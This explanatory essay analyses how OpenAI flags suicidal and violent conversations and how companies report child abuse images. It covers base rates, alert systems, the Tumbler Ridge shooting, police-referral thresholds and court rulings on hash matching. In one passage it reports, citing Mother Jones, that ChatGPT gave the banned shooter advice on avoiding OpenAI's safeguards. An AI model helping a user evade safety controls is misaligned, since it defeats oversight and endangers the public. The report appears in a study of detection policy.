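OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis and says they may change materially as its methods and users change. Because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly alter the estimates. For example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 in every 10,000 harmless messages would add 0.02 percentage points, or 40% of the message estimate, unless OpenAI corrected for it. OpenAI also warns that it can't detect a useful share of these conversations without accepting some false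 positives.

A base rate of 0.05% is five times the rate in the earlier example of a million exchanges. With the same error rates, about 8.7% of flags on single messages would be correct. That is ample reason to show a crisis line, which does little harm to a user who is not at risk, but a weak basis for contacting the user's family.

Even if the flags were perfectly accurate, there would be too many for human reviewers to handle. 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 600 full-time reviewers, so a company has to rely on software to choose the few cases that people will read.

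### Better answers and a longer memory

ChatGPT refers users who express suicidal intent to a local service, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Fallback in Claude, by contrast, gives a suspected attacker a less capable model. A person in distress needs a more careful model, and a safe user who is flagged by mistake may only have to wait longer for an answer.

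OpenAI then retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It estimates that answers about suicide and self-harm in live traffic fell short of its guidelines 65% less often after the change. On a deliberately difficult test, automated graders judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it doesn't report what share of answers fell short before or after the change, so the 65% reduction doesn't show how common such answers still are.

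The clinicians also disagreed with one another. Two of them gave the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Another qualified clinician might therefore mark down some of the answers that OpenAI counts as improvements.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed the problem of separate scores more directly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation, so a request that looks ordinary on its own can get a more cautious answer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

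In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI again does not give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as the novelist's own intention, ChatGPT could treat the novelist's unrelated questions as possible signs of danger for as long as OpenAI kept the summary.

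An outside test was less favorable. Common Sense Media, a group that rates media and technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the lawsuit cites the test's results. On more than 200 prompts that the testers thought called for a crisis response, the chatbot mentioned no hotline, professional or medical resource 25% of the time. The test measured whether a resource appeared, so a chatbot that added a hotline to every message would have passed. But leaving out any resource is a serious failure on prompts chosen because they seemed to call for a crisis response, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer one.

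### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* notes that, when Adam died, ChatGPT could not alert a real person to an imminent risk. It quotes Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, who said AI lacks the nuanced understanding to recognize psychological distress and respond appropriately. OpenAI has since added two kinds of alert. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can be alerted to signs of acute distress. Since May 2026, adults can also name a friend, relative or caregiver who can be alerted, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes.

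The chosen person has to accept an invitation within a week. If the automated system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message, without a transcript, saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user.

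A false flag at the first step produces only an unneeded warning, while a false alert may reveal something very private to a relative. Consent reduces that harm because the user has chosen who receives the alert. Requiring consent also limits who benefits, because users have to set up the feature before a crisis, and the most isolated people may have nobody to name. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts its reviewers send or the share that prove justified.

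Alerts to parents have a similar gap, because they work only when the accounts are linked. Oregon alleges that until August 2026 anyone over 13 could open an account without confirming a parent's permission, so some parents may not have known the account existed. Another lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family says that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and that nobody warned his parents in the 23 days before his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). ChatGPT had parental alerts by then, but not yet safety summaries.

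### Why OpenAI did not call the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police but was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement". Its stated reason was that people's exchanges with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

Another argument for the policy is that people who expect a visit from the police may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can respond to them. A wrong report could also bring officers to the home of someone who was grieving or writing a story. The case for the policy is weakest when a reviewer believes that a user is about to die and there is no parent or trusted contact to notify. The Raine family's lawyers say that any reasonable system would have alerted the authorities in Adam's case.

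OpenAI's two announcements from May 2026 neither repeat nor withdraw the 2025 policy, so it is unclear whether it still applies. They describe helplines, human review and messages to trusted contacts, and mention emergency services only as something ChatGPT may encourage users to call.

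## Violence flags, human review and the police

OpenAI treats threats against other people differently from self-harm, and it reports some of the users involved to the police. Its best-known decision not to report a user concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for content about violence but had not told the police.

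### What OpenAI knew and when

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack to give the company's account. She confirmed that staff had reviewed the flagged account to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police.

Other claims come from journalists and plaintiffs. In September 2026, the US magazine Mother Jones published an investigation by a reporter who had reviewed material from Van Rootselaar's chat history. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the allegations of survivors and victims' families.

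| When | What happened | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An automated system flags the account, staff review it, and OpenAI bans it without telling the police | OpenAI |
| After the flag | Some safety staff urge the company to tell the police | The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Mother Jones |
| After the flag | Investigators call the threat credible and recommend a referral, but public relations executives overrule them | Lawsuits; OpenAI denies that public relations played any part |
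| Soon after the ban | Van Rootselaar starts using a second account | OpenAI confirms the account; Mother Jones supplies the timing |
| Until February 10, 2026 | She keeps discussing violence on the second account | Mother Jones |
| February 10, 2026 | The attack | Canadian police |
| After the attacker's name becomes public | OpenAI finds the second account and gives it to the police | OpenAI |

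The flag seems to have been broad. OpenAI described the category as misuse of its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to The Sun Malaysia. One of the lawsuits quotes a narrower description, "gun violence activity and planning". A reviewer could not tell from either label whether the user was writing fiction, venting or preparing an attack. The conversations contained more information. Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar discussed a mass shooting at a shopping mall and later told ChatGPT she had named a real mall as the target and herself as the attacker, though she claimed the scenario was not real.

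The plaintiffs allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision, and that Sam Altman approved it. They allege this "on information and belief", which means they believe it but can't confirm it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. According to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts on the legal team make these judgments. Head Topics is an aggregator, and its summary gets the month of the attack wrong.

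In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. Whether they did matters more than which executive made the final decision, because if trained reviewers had read the conversations and found the threat credible, OpenAI already had far more information than a category flag provides.

OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed the second account. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice on avoiding OpenAI's safeguards. O'Leary does not say whether the classifiers flagged anything on the second account. They may have missed months of discussion of violence, or they may have flagged it and the failure was in linking the two accounts or reviewing the new flags.

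### A lower bar for a ban than for a police report

OpenAI applied different thresholds for banning the account and referring it to the police. Reviewers could ban the user if they judged that what the user had written broke the usage policy, but a referral required them to find an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which meant predicting what the user would do.

It makes sense to require more evidence for a police report than for a ban, because a wrongful report does more damage. But the threshold also depends on how much harm a report can prevent. The earlier example, with its 33% threshold, assumed far less harm than a mass shooting causes. Suppose that a wrongful report still causes a loss of 500 units, that preventing a shooting is worth 1,000,000, and that the police can stop one in five attackers reported to them. A justified report then prevents 200,000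 units of harm on average. Reporting is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 500/200,500, or about 1 in 400, which few people would call credible, let alone imminent.

Requiring that a danger be imminent also works poorly when the company bans the user. Waiting is reasonable for someone who can keep watching, as a teacher or relative often can. But a company that bans an account stops seeing the user's messages unless it detects the user's next account, so it may never learn that the danger has grown. In June 2025, the attack was eight months away, so the reviewers may have correctly applied a flawed rule.

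### How many people police would hear about

According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, British Columbia's lawyers argue that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy". It might have, but nobody knows what officers would have found in June 2025 or how they would have responded. If Mother Jones is right about the mall, a report would have pointed them to the right person but given the wrong location.

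But a call to the police would have added a different kind of evidence. OpenAI's reviewers could read only the conversations, while the police could ask about guns in the home, look up earlier incidents and talk to the family.

Knowing about the attack makes the June messages look like an obvious plan. To evaluate the decision fairly, an outsider would also have to read messages from accounts that looked just as alarming but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI has not published anything about those accounts.

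The following figures are invented. Suppose OpenAI flags 100,000 accounts for violence in a year, and 20 of them belong to people who will carry out a serious attack.

| Which accounts OpenAI reports | Reports to police | Future attackers among them | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is credible and imminent | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| Risk is credible, imminent or not | 2,200 | 10 | 220 |
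| Every account banned for violence | 20,000 | 16 | 1,250 |
| Every account flagged for violence | 100,000 | 20 | 5,000 |

Dropping the imminence requirement adds 1,800 reports and identifies six more attackers, or one for every 300 additional reports. That is better than the break-even rate of 1 in 400, so the lower threshold is worthwhile. Reporting every banned account adds another 17,800 reports and identifies six more attackers, or one for about every 3,000 additional reports, which is much worse than break-even.

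The comparison also assumes that the police treat each report equally seriously, however many they receive. Axelsson worried that people stop trusting an alarm that is nearly always false, and a police force might do the same. If officers stop one in five of the attackers they hear about, 2,200 reports prevent two attacks a year. With 20,000 reports, they would prevent fewer than two if their success rate fell below one in eight. At ten hours per report, 20,000 reports would take about 110 full-time officers, compared with 12 for 2,200 reports.

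So a somewhat lower threshold than OpenAI's could well have been better, but this depends on how well reviewers can pick out the dangerous accounts. If dropping the imminence requirement identified only one more attacker instead of six, the additional 1,800 reports would do more harm than good.

Two reported facts favor a referral in this case. Some staff reportedly argued for one before the outcome was known, although they may also have urged referrals in cases that came to nothing. Mother Jones, again citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that a group of company leaders examined about ten cases that summer. If those were all the borderline cases, OpenAI could have reported every one without overwhelming anyone.

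### The review process after the attack

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in late April, describes how a flag for violence can lead to a police report.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other software | No action, or a flag on a conversation or account |
| Review in context | Trained staff, who see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time | Dismissal, a ban, or escalation |
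| In-depth investigation | Staff who assess the level of risk with structured criteria, for a small share of cases | No referral, or a report to law enforcement |

Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. OpenAI's description contains no figures, so an outsider can't tell how many flags reach a human reviewer or how long the review takes.

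OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk before it notifies the police, but it now applies the criteria more flexibly. A user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. The attack was eight months away at that point, so OpenAI must now read "imminent" quite loosely, though outsiders can't tell how loosely.

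O'Leary also wrote in February 2026 that the company had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would have been before the attack. A company that lowers its reporting threshold could recheck accounts it had recently banned but not reported. Depending on when the new criteria took effect, this might have brought Van Rootselaar's account to the attention of the police in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check.

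In a letter to the town, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Energeticcity.ca, 2026). Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter Maya Gebala was catastrophically injured at the school, rejected the apology and said OpenAI had played "a game of chance with our community".

In October, OpenAI added responses milder than a ban. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. If the account belongs to a teenager, OpenAI plans to notify the parents. A pause gives a user less reason than a permanent ban does to open a new account that OpenAI can't connect to the old one. As another safety margin, teenagers will lose access to some practical information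 about weapons and security systems even when they show no violent intent.

### What 200 referrals leave unknown

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and claimed the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the number compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

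Without the number of flags and reviews, the total is little help in judging how strict OpenAI is. Its staff referred one in ten accounts if they reviewed 2,000, but one in a thousand if they reviewed 200,000. Nobody can estimate precision either without data on outcomes. If two of the 200 people would have carried out an attack, there was one real attacker per 100 reports, the same rate as under the strictest policy in the invented example. If 20 would have, OpenAI's referrals are much more accurate and it should probably make more of them.

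Outcomes are also hard to interpret. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented an attack or frightened a harmless person, and the record looks the same either way. Missed attackers are even harder to count, because OpenAI usually learns about them only after an attack.

OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to attack the police and to kill his son, who was eight. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet on August 13. He must have been arrested around June 20, before the third quarter began, so his case is not one of the 200.

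The case still shows what can follow a referral. The man's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had less context than Anthropic's exchange classifier uses to decide whether to stop an answer, and could not see whether the chatbot had suggested the violent ideas, played along with a story or tried to calm him down.

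OpenAI gives more detail about government requests. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

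The most useful report would give the number of accounts at each stage of the review and what the police did with each referral. It would also count the attackers whose accounts OpenAI had flagged or banned but not reported to the police. That number would be small, but it is the only direct evidence of how often the threshold for reporting is too high.

### The lawsuits

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. They accuse the defendants of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI denies the allegations. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

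British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in San Francisco on September 21. They accuse OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product, and they want it to pay for a new school and make ChatGPT safer. Part of the case concerns ChatGPT's answers rather than whether OpenAI should have called the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province objects to OpenAI's guidelines for its models, which told ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" when a user's purpose was unclear. The same instruction helps crime novelists and history students, so the court may have to weigh missed dangers against false alarms, as a developer does when setting a threshold for safety flags.

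The public may soon be able to judge some of the evidence. On December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. Readers of the logs will see much of what the reviewers saw in June 2025, but they will already know about the shooting that followed.

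### A therapist's duty to warn

Therapists have the nearest established duty. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), a student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should find by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim or calling the police. The psychologist had told the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go, so a report does not guarantee the victim's safety.

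A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people and first notices most threats through software, so it would be unreasonable to treat every automated flag as a therapist's considered judgment. The comparison becomes much closer once trained staff have read the conversations. If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people, they will have a fairly strong argument that the company knew enough to have a duty to warn someone.

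It is less clear whom OpenAI should have warned. California later narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Visitors to a shopping mall are hard to identify in advance, and the people who died were elsewhere. A duty to tell the police would avoid this problem, because the company would only have to identify the user.

Canada's Supreme Court considered what makes a danger "imminent" in Smith v. Jones (1999). A psychiatrist had examined an accused man for the man's lawyer and believed the man would attack again. The court allowed disclosure when there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. It said a threat can be imminent without a particular time limit if it creates a sense of urgency. A detailed plan with no date could therefore qualify.

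### Privacy, bias and people who stop talking

OpenAI's main reason for caution is privacy. British Columbia's lawyers reply that OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the US and the EU already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. A report would therefore have been consistent with what OpenAI had told its users. This answers the privacy objection in Van Rootselaar's case, but not for the other people who would be reported. Under the middle policy in the invented example, 2,190 of the 2,200 people reported each year would not have been planning a serious attack. Officers would have learned about their private conversations and might have come to their homes.

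Errors may also affect some groups more than others. If a classifier flagged harmless messages in one dialect twice as often as in another, and reviewers failed to correct the difference, harmless people who wrote in that dialect would be twice as likely to end up in police files. People with severe mental illness may be more likely to write something alarming, and an armed visit can be dangerous for them. OpenAI would need to compare its referrals across languages, countries and groups of users to find these differences, and it has published no such comparison.

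People with violent thoughts, like those with suicidal thoughts, could stop talking about them for fear of being reported. A dissenting judge in Tarasoff similarly warned that therapy patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts. If news of more referrals led half of all future attackers to stop mentioning their plans to ChatGPT, dropping the imminence requirement would identify five attackers instead of ten, only one more than the strict policy finds in the example. Attackers could also switch to an open model on their own computers, where no company reviews the conversation.

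No one knows how strong this effect would be. According to Mother Jones, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about her ban and kept talking about violence. But she is only one case, and she may have assumed that OpenAI would never do more than close her account.

### Proposals to require reports

Soon after the attack, Canada's federal government threatened legislation. According to The Logic, Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes if OpenAI didn't do so very quickly, and ministers mentioned planned bills on privacy and online harms. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, McGill University researchers Owen and Hayes (2026) urged ministers to cover chatbots in the online harms bill. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This access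 lets the institute examine the threshold but not change it.

Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could face prosecution for crimes connected to their products. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that she was still pressing for the change in November, when she left office after her party lost an election. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats instead of regulating themselves.

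A duty to report would take the decision away from executives who may worry about publicity, but its effect would depend on the penalties. If a company were penalized heavily for every attacker it missed but not for wrongful reports, it could minimize its penalties by reporting almost everyone it flagged. In the invented example, the police would then receive 5,000 reports for each attacker. Legislators could limit this by requiring a human review before each report, defining how likely and how serious the danger must be, and making companies publish the outcomes of their referrals. The United States already requires companies to report apparent child abuse images, and OpenAI alone sent 126,597 of those reports in the first half of 2026.

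## Child abuse image reports that give only a category

OpenAI's reviewers could read a user's conversations before deciding whether to call the police. A US police officer who receives a report of suspected child abuse images may know much less, because the reporting company may have sent a file that none of its staff has opened, under a label that fits thousands of other files. Companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a hotline organization that Congress established to collect them and pass them to the police.

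The law does not require companies to search their services for child abuse material. But as Judge Berzon explains in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a company that knows of an apparent violation must report it as soon as reasonably possible, and can be fined for knowingly failing to do so. The hotline received 18.4 million reports in 2018.

### Fingerprints and classifiers

A company can detect an illegal image by matching its hash to that of a known image, or by using a classifier to analyze the image itself. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from all the data in a file. At Google, trained staff view a suspect file and, if it appears illegal, give it one of four industry labels, which combine two age groups with two types of content. Google stores the hash and the label in a database, apparently without keeping the file. When a user uploads something, software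 calculates its hash and checks the database for a match.

Two different files are extremely unlikely to share a hash. Newsom (2026), in *United States v. Brillhart*, cites one estimate of 1 in 9.2 quintillion and another of less than 1 in a billion. The difference matters because a large service makes so many comparisons. If users upload a trillion files and the database holds 10 million hashes, the service makes 10 quintillion comparisons. At the first rate, about one upload would match by chance. At 1 in a billion, there would be 10 billion false matches, or one for every hundred uploads.

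If the first estimate is roughly right, nearly all the false flags from exact matching come from human error. A reviewer who wrongly labels a lawful picture causes a false flag every time a copy appears.

Exact matching also misses altered copies, so some tools match more loosely. In *United States v. Johnson*, Pan (2026) describes a Google tool that flags modified copies of known videos and longer videos that contain part of a known video. Neither kind of matching can find new material, so finding it requires a classifier or a person.

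| Method | What a flag means | Main cause of false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint | The file is a copy of one that a reviewer judged illegal | The reviewer's mistake |
| Loose fingerprint | The file resembles or partly contains one that a reviewer judged illegal | The reviewer's mistake, or too loose a match |
| Classifier | The image looks as if it belongs to an illegal category | Lawful images that look similar |

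A new image can be the most urgent to investigate because it may involve a child whom nobody has identified. Automated reports also give the least certain information about new images.

### Amazon's reports from AI training data

In 2025, Amazon searched data it had gathered to improve its AI models. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of pieces of content that it believed included child sexual abuse. It removed them before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, NCMEC received more than 1 million AI-related reports that year, and the vast majority of the content came from Amazon.

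Child safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could prevent police from finding perpetrators and protecting victims. Amazon said it had obtained the material from outside sources and could give no further details. It also said it had warned NCMEC when it set up the reporting channel in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable.

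All of Amazon's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were fingerprint matches to known images of real victims, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Someone had already catalogued those images, so the most useful new information was where Amazon had found another copy, which the reports left out. Without a web address, a report established little more than that a known image was still in circulation, and NCMEC or the police could not ask the site to remove the file or try to find out who had posted it.

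Amazon's explanation is plausible for data that it acquired without records of its origin. But a developer that collects files from the web can save each file's address when it downloads the file, which is much easier than tracing it later. If the data comes from a supplier, the developer can at least name the supplier and the dataset. A usable report would have included the file's origin, the date of collection, any account linked to the file, the known image it matched, how close the match was and whether a person had confirmed it.

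Cleaning training data and reporting a crime also call for different matching thresholds. Removing a harmless picture from a very large dataset does almost no damage, so a developer has good reason to match loosely and accept many false flags. But if it sends every loose match to NCMEC's hotline, staff there have to sort out the mistakes. The developer could remove everything above the low threshold and mark the closer matches in its reports, so that NCMEC could start with those.

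The reports also confused the public. NCMEC had recently started to count reports tied to AI products and their development, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). The "Generative AI" mark on reports covered both images that a model had made and images that a company had removed before training a model. Amazon's reports carried this mark, although none of them concerned an AI-generated image. Stanford CIS calculates that at least 78% of the nearly half a million reports with the mark in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes the news coverage that followed the reports.

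### The unopened files in United States v. Wilson

Google's reports usually identify an account, but they can give police only a category for the content. In June 2015, its software matched four files that Luke Wilson had attached to emails. The automatic report included the files, his email addresses, his IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) and the same industry label for each file. Nobody at Google had opened Wilson's copies. NCMEC added an approximate location and forwarded the report without opening the files either.

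An officer in San Diego then opened the files without a warrant. He used descriptions of them to get a warrant for Wilson's email account, and later got another for Wilson's home. Wilson was sentenced to 11 years in prison, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned his conviction.

The case depended on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a private party has already searched something, then without a warrant police may repeat that search but not go beyond it. In an earlier Supreme Court case, delivery workers had opened a damaged package and found white powder, so federal agents could open it again without a warrant. In another, people who received a package of films by mistake had read the boxes but had not watched the films, so the FBI needed a warrant to watch them.

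Berzon compared Google's label with the writing on the film boxes, though the boxes gave more detail. She found that by opening the files, the officer learned exactly what they showed and confirmed that they were illegal, which had only been suspected. She also found that he intruded further on Wilson's privacy than Google's software had, because reading a description of an image "is still not to see" it. A Google employee had once viewed a matching file, but it was someone else's copy, and Berzon held that this did not reduce Wilson's own right to privacy.

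The officer might have been able to get a warrant before opening the files. His application did not include the label or explain how Google had matched the files. Berzon agreed with the trial court that more information about Google's screening might have justified a warrant without descriptions of the images. A detective in the Johnson case later left what he had learned from watching the reported videos out of his warrant application. The judge who read it found that it gave enough grounds to open them, although he thought no warrant was necessary.

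### How other courts have ruled

Federal appeals courts are evenly divided on whether police need a warrant to open an exact match that no employee has viewed. The Ninth Circuit requires one, as does the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024). The Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026 with *United States v. Lowers*, in which Thacker (2026) compared a digital file to a sealed envelope. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits do not require a warrant. The Eleventh ruled most recently, in a July 2026 opinion by Newsom.

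State courts have also sided with the police. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that a California appeals court upheld the same search of Wilson's files that the Ninth Circuit rejected. In January 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that a detective did not need a warrant to view a matched Snapchat video, Courthouse News reports. The defendant, Michael Gasper, asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and Wisconsin opposed his request in a *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

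Newsom rejects the comparison with a film box because a label only describes a file, whereas software calculates a hash from the file's entire contents. He argues that a match therefore shows that a Google employee has already judged the same file, and the officer only confirms that judgment. He thinks a private search must cover the same file but need not be as thorough as the police search that follows.

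This is a strong argument that the match is accurate, but the officer still does not know what the file shows. A hash cannot be turned back into an image, so if Google has kept only the hash and a label, the officer has to open the file to find out. Newsom concentrates on whether the private party had identified illegal material, while Berzon also asks how much more the police learned about that material.

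The evidence that matching is accurate also differs between cases. In Brillhart's case, an investigator and a Google employee testified about hashes. In Nico Lowers's case, prosecutors waived a hearing and presented no evidence that Google's matching was reliable. A Google affidavit said the matching could find "very similar" images as well as exact ones. Pan left the question open in Johnson's case partly because of such loose matching. She knew of no court that had applied the private-search rule to an inexact match.

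Judge Randolph, who agreed with Pan's result, would have decided the issue on simpler grounds. In his view, Johnson could not reasonably expect privacy in his files because Google had told him that it might scan them and would report illegal ones. Randolph also compared the software to a drug-sniffing dog. Thacker had already rejected both arguments in the Lowers case. She held that a company's warning reduces a user's privacy without ending it, and that a dog's signal allows police to search a car without a warrant partly because the car might be driven away, a risk that did not apply to Google's copies of the files.

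Despite the disagreement, Maher, Lowers and Johnson all stayed convicted because the courts found other reasons to allow the evidence. But the rulings create a serious problem for reports based only on a classifier. Newsom's argument relies on an employee having seen the same file before, and no employee has seen a new image. He also expressly leaves open whether a private search needs any human involvement. A company that wants police to act quickly on a classifier's flag should therefore have someone confirm it or give the police enough information to get a warrant.

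### What police need in a report

OpenAI sent the hotline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, covering 126,226 pieces of content. There were 371 more reports than pieces of content, so some reports may have included no file, perhaps because they concerned written requests. OpenAI's totals do not separate images users uploaded from images they tried to generate, or fingerprint matches from classifier flags, and they do not show how many items its staff confirmed. The totals therefore measure how much OpenAI reports, but not how useful the reports are.

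A legal duty to report encourages companies to send more reports. A company risks a fine if it knowingly withholds a report, but a vague or mistaken report mostly makes work for NCMEC, the police and the user. Thacker reads the duty as covering even debatable material. That reading is reasonable for such a serious crime, but it can take a lot of investigators' time. At five minutes each, Amazon's 380,000 reports would have occupied about 30 people full time for half a year.

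| What police need | Why they need it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | To find the person, site or dataset involved | Amazon's reports did not identify a source |
| Context | To show a judge why the match is good evidence | Wilson's officer relied on opening the files |
| Confirmation | To know which files a person has already viewed | Johnson's detective received about 220 files that no Google employee had viewed |

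Even a report that includes an IP address can send police to the wrong place. In September 2019, Google reported 156 files from Lowers's account within days of their upload. An NCMEC employee thought the IP address belonged to Bedford County, Virginia, and the report sat there for about half a year before an investigator traced the connection to a home in Chesapeake. Police there searched the home in October 2020 and seized ten devices from a couple with two young children, but the devices held nothing illegal. The couple's adult son, Lowers, had moved to North Carolina. An IP address can identify a household's connection but not who used it, so police also need account details and upload times.

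Google's staff had opened and confirmed 31 of the 156 files, and the company's report stated which ones. But the Chesapeake detective based her warrant application on three files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened. If she had used the confirmed files instead, she could probably have obtained a warrant to open the rest. A company can therefore make a large report usable by confirming a sample and marking it clearly, which also limits how much disturbing material its reviewers have to see.
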